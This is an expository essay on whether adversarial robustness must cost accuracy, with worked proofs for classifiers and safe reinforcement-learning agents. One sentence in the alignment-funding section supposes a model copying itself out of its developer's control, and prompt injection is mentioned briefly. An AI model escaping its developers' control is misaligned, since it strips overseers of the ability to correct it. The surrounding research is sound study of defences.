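# Must Robustness Cost Capability? Worst-Case Safety Constraints in Classifiers and Agents

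## What would it mean for robustness to cost capability?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning system's ability to keep giving correct answers when somebody deliberately tampers with its input. Much of the research on it concerns image classifiers, programs that label pictures as, for example, "cat" or "lorry". By 2014 researchers had found that changes too small for a person to notice could make an otherwise accurate classifier return the wrong label with high confidence. The best-known defence is to train the classifier on tampered pictures. This partly works, but the classifier usually gets more untampered pictures wrong than it would have otherwise.

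That loss has not gone away. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still treats it as a common drawback of the method and lists several rival explanations for it. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust image classifiers with ordinary ones, found that the newest robust models come closer to ordinary accuracy than the early ones did, but the gap remains substantial on harder sets of images. Whether anyone can close the gap depends on its cause. The task itself might make it unavoidable, or it might result from too little data, too little computing power, or training methods that still need improvement. The same question arises for machines that act, such as a robot that has to stay inside a boundary while somebody feeds it false position readings.

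### A classifier

For a classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test photographs it labels correctly. Suppose an adversary can add a change δ to each photograph, as long as the size of δ stays within a perturbation budget ε. A norm is a way of measuring that size. Under the ℓ∞ norm, a common choice, the size of δ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets the adversary shift every pixel value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

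Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can try every change, so experimenters run strong attacks and count the images that are still labelled correctly. This gives an upper estimate, since a better attack can only lower it. The usual test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and counts an image only if the classifier withstands all of them. Classifiers with no training against tampering score very poorly. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports AutoAttack results for image models defended only against privacy leaks, and every one scored 0% at a budget of about 8/255. Experimenters can also get a lower estimate by proving mathematically that no change within the budget alters the label. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes such certificates as rigorous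 but often conservative, so the true figure may be well above the proven one.

The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training on the worst perturbed version of each example that an attack can find. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

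Here x is a picture and y its correct label, both drawn from a distribution D. θ stands for the network's adjustable weights, and L is the loss, a penalty that grows as the network's output moves away from y. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change to each training picture that raises the loss most. Mądry and colleagues did this with projected gradient descent, which works out which way to nudge each pixel to raise the loss, takes a small step that way, moves the picture back inside the budget if the step took it outside, and repeats. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the pictures the attack produces. When ε is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

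The inner search could miss the worst change. To see how likely that was, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five test pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that attacks of the same kind would not find a much worse change, but it does not rule out that other kinds of attack would.

### A robot

The robot example is a simulated task from *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022). A small car earns reward for driving clockwise around a circle, but it must stay within a safe region narrower than the circle. The route that earns the most reward goes outside that region, so the car has to give up some reward to stay safe.

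The car follows a policy π, the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes. At each step it receives some reward, and a penalty, called a cost, if it leaves the safe region. V_r(π) is the expected total reward under the policy and V_c(π) is the expected total cost, with later steps counting slightly less than earlier ones. A constrained Markov decision process is a sequential task in which the agent maximises V_r(π) while keeping V_c(π) at or below a threshold κ. Because the constraint applies to an expectation, the car may still leave the safe region occasionally when κ is above zero.

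The attacker in this setting is an observational adversary, who changes what the agent sees, within the budget, but not the true state of the world. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates. The car is at position s, but the GPS reading gives a nearby position ν(s). The policy picks an action suited to ν(s), and the car then moves from s, possibly into a wall. Ordinary models of noisy sensors don't cover this case, because they assign a fixed probability to each error, while the adversary picks the worst error available.

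A policy is robustly safe if its expected cost stays within κ under every allowed observational adversary, so whether a policy qualifies depends on which adversaries are allowed. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same cost threshold but studies an adversary whose falsifications build on one another. The adversary can change its falsifications only by a limited amount from one step to the next, and this limit loosens as the attack goes on. A policy that is safe against a simpler adversary may fail against this one.

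### The price of robustness

With those pieces the cost of robustness has an exact definition. Let F₀ be the set of policies that are safe without an attacker, and let F_ε be the set that are safe under every adversary within the budget. Writing π∘ν for a policy acting on readings that adversary ν has falsified:

$$F_0=\{\pi : V_c(\pi)\le\kappa\}$$

$$F_\epsilon=\{\pi : V_c(\pi\circ\nu)\le\kappa\ \text{ for every } \nu \text{ within budget } \epsilon\}$$

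$$\text{Price}(\epsilon)=\max_{\pi\in F_0}V_r(\pi)\;-\;\max_{\pi\in F_\epsilon}V_r(\pi)$$

Both terms measure reward on a day when nobody attacks.

The capability lost to robustness is never negative. An adversary with budget ε can leave the true reading unchanged, because that reading is at distance zero from itself. So any policy that is safe against every allowed adversary is also safe when the adversary does nothing, and therefore belongs to F₀. This means F_ε lies inside F₀, so the best policy in F_ε cannot beat the best in F₀. By the same reasoning, the capability loss never decreases as the budget grows. If the budget is so large that F_ε is empty, no robustly safe policy exists and the capability loss has no finite value.

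Robustness loses no capability when at least one of the best policies in F₀ is also in F_ε. For example, suppose a delivery robot works in a yard with a painted line it must never cross, and an adversary can shift its position reading by 10 centimetres. Driving right up to the line is safe when the readings are accurate but unsafe when they are false, so a robustly safe policy has to aim 10 centimetres short. If the reward keeps rising all the way to the line, the robot gives up the reward from the last 10 centimetres every day, whether or not it is attacked, and this lost reward is the loss in capability. If all the parcels are in the middle of the yard, the robot gives up no reward.

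For classifiers, capability is measured by clean accuracy instead of reward, and the safety requirement is a minimum level of robust accuracy. The benchmark is the Bayes classifier, which has the highest clean accuracy that the data distribution allows. The capability lost to robustness is the Bayes classifier's clean accuracy minus the highest clean accuracy among classifiers that meet the requirement.

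People often confuse the capability a system loses by being made robust with the further loss it suffers during an attack. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate the two by splitting a classifier's error under attack into natural error and boundary error. Natural error is the classifier's mistakes on clean inputs, and any capability lost to robustness shows up there. Boundary error is the further loss under attack, and it comes from inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within ε of a point where its label flips.

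Their toy example has inputs on a line from 0 to 1, with labels that alternate in stripes of width ε. The Bayes classifier follows the stripes and labels every clean input correctly, but its robust accuracy is 0% because the adversary can push any point into the next stripe. A classifier that always answers "positive" is right half the time, with or without an attack. Its 50% robust accuracy is the best any classifier can achieve here, and reaching it requires giving up perfect accuracy on clean inputs. The constant classifier loses no accuracy under attack, so a system that performs the same with and without an attacker may perform badly in both cases.

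Published objectives for agents also differ on this point. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) maximises the attack-free return subject to a floor on the worst-case return, which has the same form as the price defined above. Liu and colleagues instead score the reward that the agent earns while under attack. *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) reports both kinds of gap for a classic control problem. The robust policy had dramatically lower worst-case costs, and its costs in ordinary conditions were not substantially higher. The adversary there chooses the probability distribution of random disturbances rather than falsifying each reading, so the result does not carry over directly, but it does show that a price close to zero is plausible.

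The measured capability gap between an ordinary system and a robust one can be negative, even though the gap between the best possible systems cannot. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when they had few training examples, most clearly on handwritten digits, but reduced it as they added more. The 2020 experiments by Zhang, Chen and colleagues likewise produced robust policies that did noticeably better in several environments with no adversary present. These results don't contradict the proof, because experiments compare trained systems rather than the best possible ones, and ordinary training may have fallen further short of its best. Such shortfalls can make the measured gap larger or smaller than the gap between the best possible systems.

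### Four meanings of "unavoidable"

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, set out four possible reasons why every known classification algorithm was vulnerable to attack. With one small extension, their list also sorts out claims that robustness must cost capability. Call a system suitable if it meets the worst-case requirement and gives up no ordinary performance. "The loss is unavoidable" can then mean any of these:

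1. No suitable system exists.
2. One exists, but realistic amounts of data cannot identify it.
3. One exists, but it is too large or too hard to compute.
4. One exists within reach, and present methods fail to find it.

The word "large" extends the third item, which Bubeck and colleagues meant to cover only computation. Mądry and colleagues found that networks need significantly more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to label ordinary pictures.

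Robustness necessarily reduces capability only if no system can be both robust and as capable as the best non-robust one. That would be a fact about the task, and more data or hardware would not change it. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task where no such system exists. One does exist when any two inputs of different classes lie at least 2r apart (r-separation) and the perturbation budget is below r. Researchers disagree about natural images. Bubeck and colleagues point to humans, who seem to classify pictures robustly and with few errors. Tsipras and colleagues reply that machines beat humans on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore. If so, the human example doesn't show that full accuracy and robustness are compatible. The reply seems fair for measured comparisons at the very top of the accuracy range, but much weaker as an explanation of large losses.

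Whether a system can be both robust and capable also depends on which systems are considered. For example, a curve may separate two classes robustly even if no straight line does. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, proved that when classifiers can be arbitrarily complex, robust ones stay geometrically close to the Bayes classifier. The distance is at most of order √ε, or of order ε if the Bayes classifier is regular enough. They contrast this with earlier incompatibility results, which concerned simple families of classifiers.

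A proof that a robust classifier exists may be of little practical help. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows that robust classifiers exist for a broad class of data distributions, but notes that its general proof gives no algorithm for building them and so does not conflict with computational hardness results. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) distinguishes between a robust classifier that exists as a mathematical function, one that runs efficiently, and one that an efficient learner could find.

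Among present methods, agents give a clear example of performance lost because of a poor training method, not because robustness required it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried the obvious transfer from image classification, adding attacked observations to the agent's training data. In most environments, training became unstable and performance fell, or the agent gained little protection against strong attacks. A penalty designed for sequential tasks, which discourages the policy from acting very differently on neighbouring observations, did much better.

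A single system that is both robust and as accurate as the Bayes classifier refutes all four versions of the claim for that task and budget. A proof that such a system exists refutes only the version that says none does. A failed training run is consistent with all four, so it refutes none of them. A measured loss may also have several causes, in which case better methods would recover only part of it.

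### Why alignment researchers ask

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, helps back a fund started in 2025 for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round gave more than £27 million to over 60 projects, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the other funders. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, which covers worst-case robustness in the fund's research agenda, argues that a safety case built on average behaviour offers little assurance if an attacker can force a model into rare, unsafe states. A single error in medicine or law could do substantial harm, and one in automated AI research could let a model copy itself out of its developer's control.

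The agenda lists this among its established problems: adversarial training matters for removing worst-case behaviour, but it can generalise poorly and "harms benign capability". It suggests possible alternatives such as latent adversarial training, which perturbs a network's internal representations instead of its input. These can recover capability only to the extent that current methods cause the loss. If the task itself forces the loss, developers will have to decide how much usefulness to give up for safety, and competition will push them to give up little.

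Another question in the agenda is whether prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads, can be treated as a perturbation with its own budget. That would bring language models under the same mathematics as the cat photographs. For now, the agenda's support for the harm to benign capability is weaker than its flat wording suggests. It cites Tsipras and colleagues, whose theorem covers one artificial distribution and whose experiments covered image classifiers.

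## Can a task force accurate classifiers to be fragile?

It can, and the best-known proof is about half a page long. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a labelling task in which every highly accurate classifier fails under a small attack, regardless of its design or how much data it was trained on. Because the task is artificial, we still need to know which of its properties cause the fragility and whether real data share them.

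### One strong feature and many weak ones

Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numbers called features. The first feature is strong: it equals the label with probability p. The other d features are weak. Each follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with variance 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

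When p = 0.95, d = 900 and η = 3/√d = 0.1, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label about 54% of the time. Averaging all 900 cancels most of the noise. The average has a mean of 0.1y and a standard deviation of about 0.033, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side. Its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

Now suppose an adversary can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.2. Subtracting 0.2y from each weak feature moves its mean from 0.1y to −0.1y. The average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time, so the averaging classifier's robust accuracy is about 0.1%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.2 cannot flip its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

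### Why no cleverer classifier escapes

Perhaps a better classifier could combine the two kinds of feature and get the best of both. Tsipras and colleagues proved that it can't. If a classifier's clean error is at most e, then against an ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of at least 2η,

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,e$$

The proof uses one fixed attack, which subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature. The adversary needs to know the label but nothing about the classifier. After the attack, the weak features of a +1 input have exactly the distribution they normally have in a −1 input, and vice versa.

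So the strong feature and the weak features point either to the same label or to different ones. Let A be the probability that the classifier predicts the opposite label when they agree, and B the probability that it predicts the strong feature's label when they disagree (each averaged over the two labels).

On clean inputs the weak features always point to the true label. The strong feature agrees with them with probability p, and then the classifier errs with probability A. Otherwise the strong feature is wrong, and the classifier errs if it follows it:

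$$\text{clean error}=pA+(1-p)B$$

Under attack the weak features always point to the false label. With probability p the strong feature is right and disagrees with them, so the classifier is right if it follows the strong feature. Otherwise everything points the wrong way, and it is right only if it goes against everything:

$$\text{accuracy under attack}=pB+(1-p)A$$

Because p is at least one half, the second expression is at most p/(1 − p) times the first, which proves the theorem. The important quantity is B. When the features disagree, the strong feature is wrong on clean data, but the weak ones are wrong under this attack. The classifier cannot distinguish these cases, so any rule that is accurate in one is inaccurate in the other.

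With p = 0.95 the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, which gives these figures:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Any classifier with 99% clean accuracy | 99% | at most 19% |
| Any classifier with 96% clean accuracy | 96% | at most 76% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |

Going from 99% to 95% clean accuracy can therefore raise robust accuracy by at least 76 points. The bound also implies that a robust accuracy of 95% requires a clean error of at least 95%/19, or 5%, so no classifier that robust has higher clean accuracy than the strong feature alone. The Bayes classifier, which weighs all the features together, has a clean accuracy of about 99.95%. Requiring 95% robust accuracy thus lowers the best achievable clean accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

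The proof places no restriction on the classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe the result as one about linear classifiers. A and B are defined for any rule, including a deep network of unlimited size, so the result also applies to more flexible networks.

In a second theorem in the same paper, Tsipras and colleagues proved that ordinary training of a support vector machine, a standard linear method, on a slightly easier version of the task gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training instead produces a classifier that relies on the strong feature. They saw a similar pattern when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The ordinary classifier used even pixels weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one used only pixels whose correlation was above a cutoff set by the budget. This is some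 evidence that the mechanism exists outside the invented task, though only for linear classifiers on two digits.

### Natural error and boundary error

The split that Zhang and colleagues made between natural and boundary error shows where each classifier fails. For a classifier f, the two add up exactly to the robust error, which is 100% minus the robust accuracy:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)=R_{\text{nat}}(f)+R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

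In the task above, the averaging classifier has a natural error of about 0.1% and a boundary error of 99.7%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has a natural error of 5% and a boundary error of 0%.

In their striped example, the Bayes classifier's robust error is all boundary error and the constant classifier's is all natural error. No classifier gets below 50% robust error, because each point x in one stripe can be paired with the point x + ε in the next, which has the opposite label. To be robustly correct at x, a classifier must give x's label to everything within ε, including x + ε, where that label is wrong. At most one point of each pair can therefore be robustly correct. The task has no noise, since position completely determines the label, so a trade-off can exist even when the Bayes classifier is perfect.

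Zhang and colleagues turned the split into a training method called TRADES, which minimises

$$\mathbb E\Big[\phi\big(f(X)Y\big)+\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\epsilon}\phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

Here f(X) is a score whose sign gives the label, and φ is a smooth penalty that is large when its argument is negative. The first term penalises wrong answers on clean inputs. The second penalises scores that change between an input and its neighbours, whether or not the answer was right. On the stripes, a large λ leads to the Bayes classifier and a small one to the constant classifier. The method lets a developer choose a point on the trade-off, but it can't remove the trade-off when the task imposes one.

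### A low robust score that costs nothing

Poor robust accuracy is not in itself evidence of a trade-off. Suppose inputs are single numbers from two equally common Gaussian classes with means +1 and −1 and variance 1. The Bayes classifier puts its threshold at 0 and has a clean error of 15.9%. With a perturbation budget of 0.5, its robust error is 30.9%.

Still, no other classifier is more robust. An adversary's strongest attack on a threshold classifier is to push every input 0.5 towards the threshold. This is equivalent to moving the class means from ±1 to ±0.5, and the best threshold between those means is also 0. Robustness is poor here because the classes overlap, and the developer can get the best robustness available without losing any clean accuracy.

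That changes when one class is rarer. Let the positive class have a share of 25% and the negative class 75%. The Bayes threshold then moves towards the rare class, because a borderline input more probably belongs to the common one. With class means at ±μ, the best thresholds without and with an adversary are

$$c_0=\frac{\ln 3}{2\mu}\qquad\qquad c_\epsilon=\frac{\ln 3}{2(\mu-\epsilon)}$$

where 3 is the ratio of the class shares. For μ = 1 and ε = 0.5:

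| | Bayes threshold (0.55) | Most robust threshold (1.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 12.7% | 14.8% |
| Robust error | 24.0% | 22.3% |
| Clean accuracy on the common class | 93.9% | 98.2% |
| Clean accuracy on the rare class | 67.4% | 46.1% |

The attack makes the input weaker evidence about the class, so the best response is to rely more on which class is common. Overall clean error rises by only about 2 points, but the robust classifier misclassifies more than half of the rare class. If the rare class were dangerous, such as a tumour or an obstacle in the road, overall error would badly understate the harm. As the budget approaches 1, the threshold grows without limit, until the classifier assigns everything to the common class.

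*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) proves the general version for every classifier, not only thresholds, and for inputs with any number of features. The adversary has an ℓ2 budget, which limits the straight-line length of the change. For a Gaussian class, among all error regions with the same probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when an adversary widens it by ε. The proof therefore replaces the two error regions of an arbitrary classifier with half-spaces of equal probability. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis tests, shows that these half-spaces overlap. Trimming the overlap leaves a flat boundary that is no worse on either clean or robust error, so a neural network cannot improve on it in this task by using a more complicated boundary.

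They also found a harsher effect with three classes in a row, even though the classes had almost equal shares (35%, 30% and 35%). In their example, a classifier that never chooses the middle class has a lower robust error than the Bayes classifier, but its clean error is at least 30% because it gets every input from that class wrong.

The loss is not always large, and a trade-off that provably exists may be too small to notice. In the two-class example, a budget of 0.1 moves the threshold only from 0.55 to 0.61 and raises clean error by about 0.03 percentage points. For small budgets, the boundary moves roughly in proportion to ε, in line with the bound of Morris and colleagues. Clean error grows only with the square of that movement, because the Bayes threshold is at the minimum of a smooth error curve.

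### The shape of the budget matters

Equal class shares remove the trade-off when all the features have the same variance and the adversary has an ℓ2 budget, but not in general. Suppose two equally common classes have one feature with mean ±1 and 100 features with mean ±0.1, all with variance 1. The Bayes classifier uses all 101 features and has a clean accuracy of 92%. It is also the most robust classifier against an ℓ2 budget, so robustness requires no loss of clean accuracy.

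An ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 lets the adversary change all 101 features by 0.2 at once, and the Bayes classifier's robust accuracy drops to 44%. Dobriban and colleagues showed that the most robust linear classifier under an ℓ∞ budget of ε ignores any feature whose class mean is smaller than ε. Here it keeps only the first feature. Its robust accuracy is 79%, and its clean accuracy is 84%, about 8 points below the Bayes classifier's clean accuracy. The data are the same in both cases, and only the adversary's options differ. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) also proves that, outside a special case, adversarial training on balanced Gaussian classes with unlimited data leads to a clean error that exceeds the Bayes error by a fixed amount.

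The loss in accuracy also depends on requiring the classifier to withstand every allowed change. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) extends the two-Gaussian argument to classifiers that may fail on a small share ρ of the possible changes to each input. The budget ε in the threshold formula is then replaced by the distance from the centre of the ball of allowed changes to a cap that holds a share ρ of its volume. In high dimensions this distance is much shorter than ε, because nearly all of the ball's volume lies close to any flat slice through its centre. With 3,072 dimensions, the size of a small colour photograph, and ρ = 1%, it is only about 4% of ε, so almost all of the loss in the Gaussian example would disappear. This relaxation does not help against an attacker who can search for the remaining 1%, but it may suit a developer who mainly fears random faults.

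### Predicting a number

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, found a trade-off between accuracy and robustness even when the task is to predict a number, where errors are not all-or-nothing as they are in classification. The true value is a weighted sum of Gaussian features plus random noise, and the model estimates the weights θ. Its error is the squared difference between its prediction and the true value.

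An ℓ2 adversary with budget ε can increase the size of the prediction error by up to ε times the length of the weight vector θ. Smaller weights limit this increase, but they also make predictions on clean inputs too close to zero. Javanmard and colleagues proved that every model on the best trade-off curve uses the true weights multiplied by a single factor of at most 1.

Under their formula, if the true weights have length 1, the noise has variance 1 and ε = 0.5, the most robust model shrinks the weights to about 52% of their true values. This raises average squared error on clean inputs from 1.00 to 1.23 and lowers it under attack from 2.05 to 1.76. More data would not help, since the formula already assumes unlimited data. The same paper proves that adversarial training reaches the best curve as data become plentiful, so the training method is not at fault either.

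By the same formula, however, if the outcome contains no noise and ε is at most √(2/π), about 0.8, the true weights are already the most robust ones, so robustness requires no loss of accuracy. With any noise, shrinking the weights somewhat helps against the adversary but reduces accuracy on clean inputs.

### When the change alters the true label

All these examples rely on the original label staying correct after the attack, which is false if the attack budget is large enough. Changing enough pixels turns a picture of a 3 into a picture of a 5, and a classifier that still answers "3" is robust by the usual definition even though its answer is now wrong.

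Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. Their program moved a digit, within an ℓ∞ budget, towards the closest training image of a different digit. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. The researchers asked 40 people to label the results, and counted an image as a success if at least 70% agreed on a new label. The program changed the human label of 21 images out of 100 at a budget of 0.3, and 37 at 0.4. The hand-edited images at 0.4 succeeded 88% of the time.

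One classifier had a mathematical guarantee of at least 87% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.4. It kept the original label on 96% of the program's images, so the guarantee held. But it agreed with people on just over 60% of those images and on 12% of the handmade ones. Ordinary classifiers did better on this test. Of the images that people had relabelled at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with them on 33%, while an adversarially trained network agreed on none.

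All the classifiers in that last comparison had about 99% clean accuracy, so measuring the tradeoff between robustness and clean accuracy doesn't reveal this kind of loss. MNIST contains tidy, centred digits and hardly any of the in-between images that expose the problem. A classifier can therefore rely on cues that hold in the dataset but not in the world. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to an 8 in MNIST, even under a perturbation budget of 0.4, but it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

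Choosing a smaller budget helps only partly, because the usual norms are a poor measure of how much an image's meaning changes. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise of the same ℓ2 size to the original. The noise was invisible, but any fixed ℓ2 budget that allows it also allows the pineapple. They also proved that it is as hard to construct a distance measure that always ranks images of the same class as closer than images of other classes as it is to construct a perfect classifier. With such a measure, one could label any image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

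The problem also seems to affect CIFAR-10, the standard test for photographs, which consists of small images in ten classes. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model at the common budget of 8/255. They estimated that about 10% of all attacked test images no longer fit their original label. The human study was small, so the figure is rough. If it is about right, human-level vision would score around 90% on this benchmark, and a classifier that scored 100% would be mislabeling some of the attacked images.

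### What the proofs assume about the data

In each classification example, the adversary can move many inputs into the other class's region. The stripes touch, and Gaussian classes overlap everywhere. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, a change of only 0.2 in each of 900 features moves an input a straight-line distance of 6, which is exactly the distance between the centres of the two classes' weak features. Their theorem also needs p to be below 1, because if the strong feature were always right, a classifier that used it alone would be perfect on both measures.

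Natural images may not be like this. Dobriban and colleagues point out that a mixture of Gaussians is never r-separated, and that cutting off the tails to create a gap would cause a large test error. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) starts from data whose classes are separated by a gap, where the impossibility proofs do not apply. The proofs therefore cannot by themselves explain the accuracy gaps that *VanillaBench* measured in robust image classifiers.

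The positive theorem of Morris and colleagues also has conditions. Each class must have a continuous density, and one density must overtake the other at a steady rate across the Bayes boundary. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues uses a feature that takes only the values +1 and −1, which has no such density, so the two theorems do not contradict each other. The constant in the bound of Morris and colleagues can also grow in proportion to the number of dimensions, so the bound allows the boundary to move considerably when an input has thousands of pixels.

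Another family of proofs concludes that robust classifiers are impossible in high dimensions, because almost every input lies close to some error. According to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), these proofs assume that the data are spread fairly evenly. The proofs do not apply to data that are localised, meaning that much of the probability is packed into a tiny volume. A robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised, but a guarantee also requires distance between the classes, because two localised classes can lie side by side.

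## Does the trade-off vanish when classes are well separated?

The trade-off vanishes if every pair of inputs from different classes is far enough apart, and the proof takes a few lines. It is much less clear whether photographs meet that condition. Nobody can compare every possible cat photo with every possible dog photo, and existing image collections pass the usual check too easily for it to be strong evidence.

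### A classifier built from distances

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues call a data distribution r-separated if any two inputs with different labels lie at least 2r apart, in the same norm that limits the attack. Suppose somebody knew every input that each class can produce, a set called the class's support. Write X_i for the support of class i, and dist(x, X_i) for the distance from x to the nearest point of that support. The classifier picks the class whose support is nearest:

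$$g(x)=\arg\min_i\ \text{dist}(x,X_i)$$

This labels every clean input correctly, because an input x of class y is at distance 0 from X_y and at least 2r from every other support. Now let an adversary with a budget ε below r move x to x′. The new point is still within ε of X_y, since x itself belongs to X_y. For any other class j, the triangle inequality gives

$$\text{dist}(x',X_j)\;\ge\;\text{dist}(x,X_j)-\text{dist}(x,x')\;\ge\;2r-\epsilon\;>\;\epsilon\;\ge\;\text{dist}(x',X_y)$$

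So class y is still the nearest and the label does not change. Clean and robust accuracy are both 100%, and robustness costs nothing. (At a budget of exactly r, two classes could tie.)

The same reasoning covers classifiers that don't use distances. Dividing each distance by r gives every class a score. On clean inputs the right class's score is at least 2 below the others, and moving an input by r changes each score by at most 1. Yang and colleagues proved that any scores with these two properties make a classifier robust. A function whose output changes at a limited rate is called Lipschitz, and a neural network could in principle compute one.

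Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2023) object in *On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers* that classifiers that are robust in separate regions cannot always be joined into one continuous function. This may matter when classes touch, but it doesn't affect this proof, because the distance to a set is defined everywhere and varies continuously, so there are no pieces to join.

### How far apart the images are

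Yang and colleagues then measured four image collections: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (some of the classes from a large photograph collection). For each training image they found the nearest training image of a different class under the ℓ∞ norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They did the same for each test image, again searching the training set. The smallest distances are estimates of 2r:

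| Collection | Budget ε | Smallest distance, training images | Smallest distance, test images | r/ε (training images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

In every row r is larger than ε, so these images meet the theorem's condition. The margin is smaller than the paper's description of the separation as 3 to 7 times the typical budget suggests, because that description compares ε with 2r, while the theorem needs ε to be below r. For SVHN, r is only 1.5 times ε. Restricted ImageNet is well outside the quoted range on either measure. MNIST, with an r of about 0.37, meets the condition at the budget of 0.3 that Tramèr and colleagues tested, but not at their budget of 0.4.

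The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures leave out a few images. SVHN contained one picture twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and a very noisy picture that was too close to one of a different class. Removing three examples out of 73,257 raised the smallest distance from zero to 0.094. In Restricted ImageNet, three pictures appeared twice with different labels, such as "cat" and "dog", and two more were very noisy.

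These removals barely weaken the argument. Three examples are 0.004% of the SVHN training set, and if the classes are separated for all but a tiny share of inputs, the distance classifier still handles the rest.

### Why a separated sample proves little

The more serious problem is that almost any collection of photographs would pass the separation test. Two CIFAR-10 images are within 2ε of each other under the ℓ∞ norm only if each of their 3,072 pixel values differs by at most about 16 on a 0–255 scale, which almost never happens with unrelated photographs.

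In a control experiment in the same paper, Yang and colleagues gave the images random labels and measured the distances again. The smallest distances in CIFAR-10 were 0.125 among training images and 0.098 from test to training images, both still above 2ε, or 0.062. The smallest distances in MNIST were also above its 2ε. The researchers stress that real labels give larger separations than random ones, which is true of the smallest distances. But no classifier can predict the random label of a new image, so separation above 2ε cannot show that there is an accurate and robust classifier for new images.

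The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues is an even better check because we know the answer for it. Its classes are not separated for any r. The weak features are Gaussian and can take any value, so inputs from opposite classes can be arbitrarily close on them. The strong feature usually keeps the classes 2 apart, but it is sometimes wrong, and then inputs from opposite classes can share its value.

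Yet a sample from this task would look very well separated. Suppose we draw 60,000 inputs with 900 weak features each. Two inputs are close only if all 900 noisy values nearly match. A short calculation puts the closest pair from opposite classes a little over 3 apart, which is about 16 times the adversary's budget of 0.2. The same ratio for CIFAR-10 is 7. So by this test, a task on which accuracy and robustness provably conflict would look better separated than CIFAR-10.

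Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish perfect accuracy and robustness on the full distribution. They argue that close pairs must at least be rare, since none appeared in the test sets. For CIFAR-10, finding none among 10,000 test images suggests that fewer than about 0.03% of such images have a close neighbour of another class in this particular training set. It provides very little evidence about possible neighbours that were never photographed. Their conclusion that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic" is therefore plausible but unproven.

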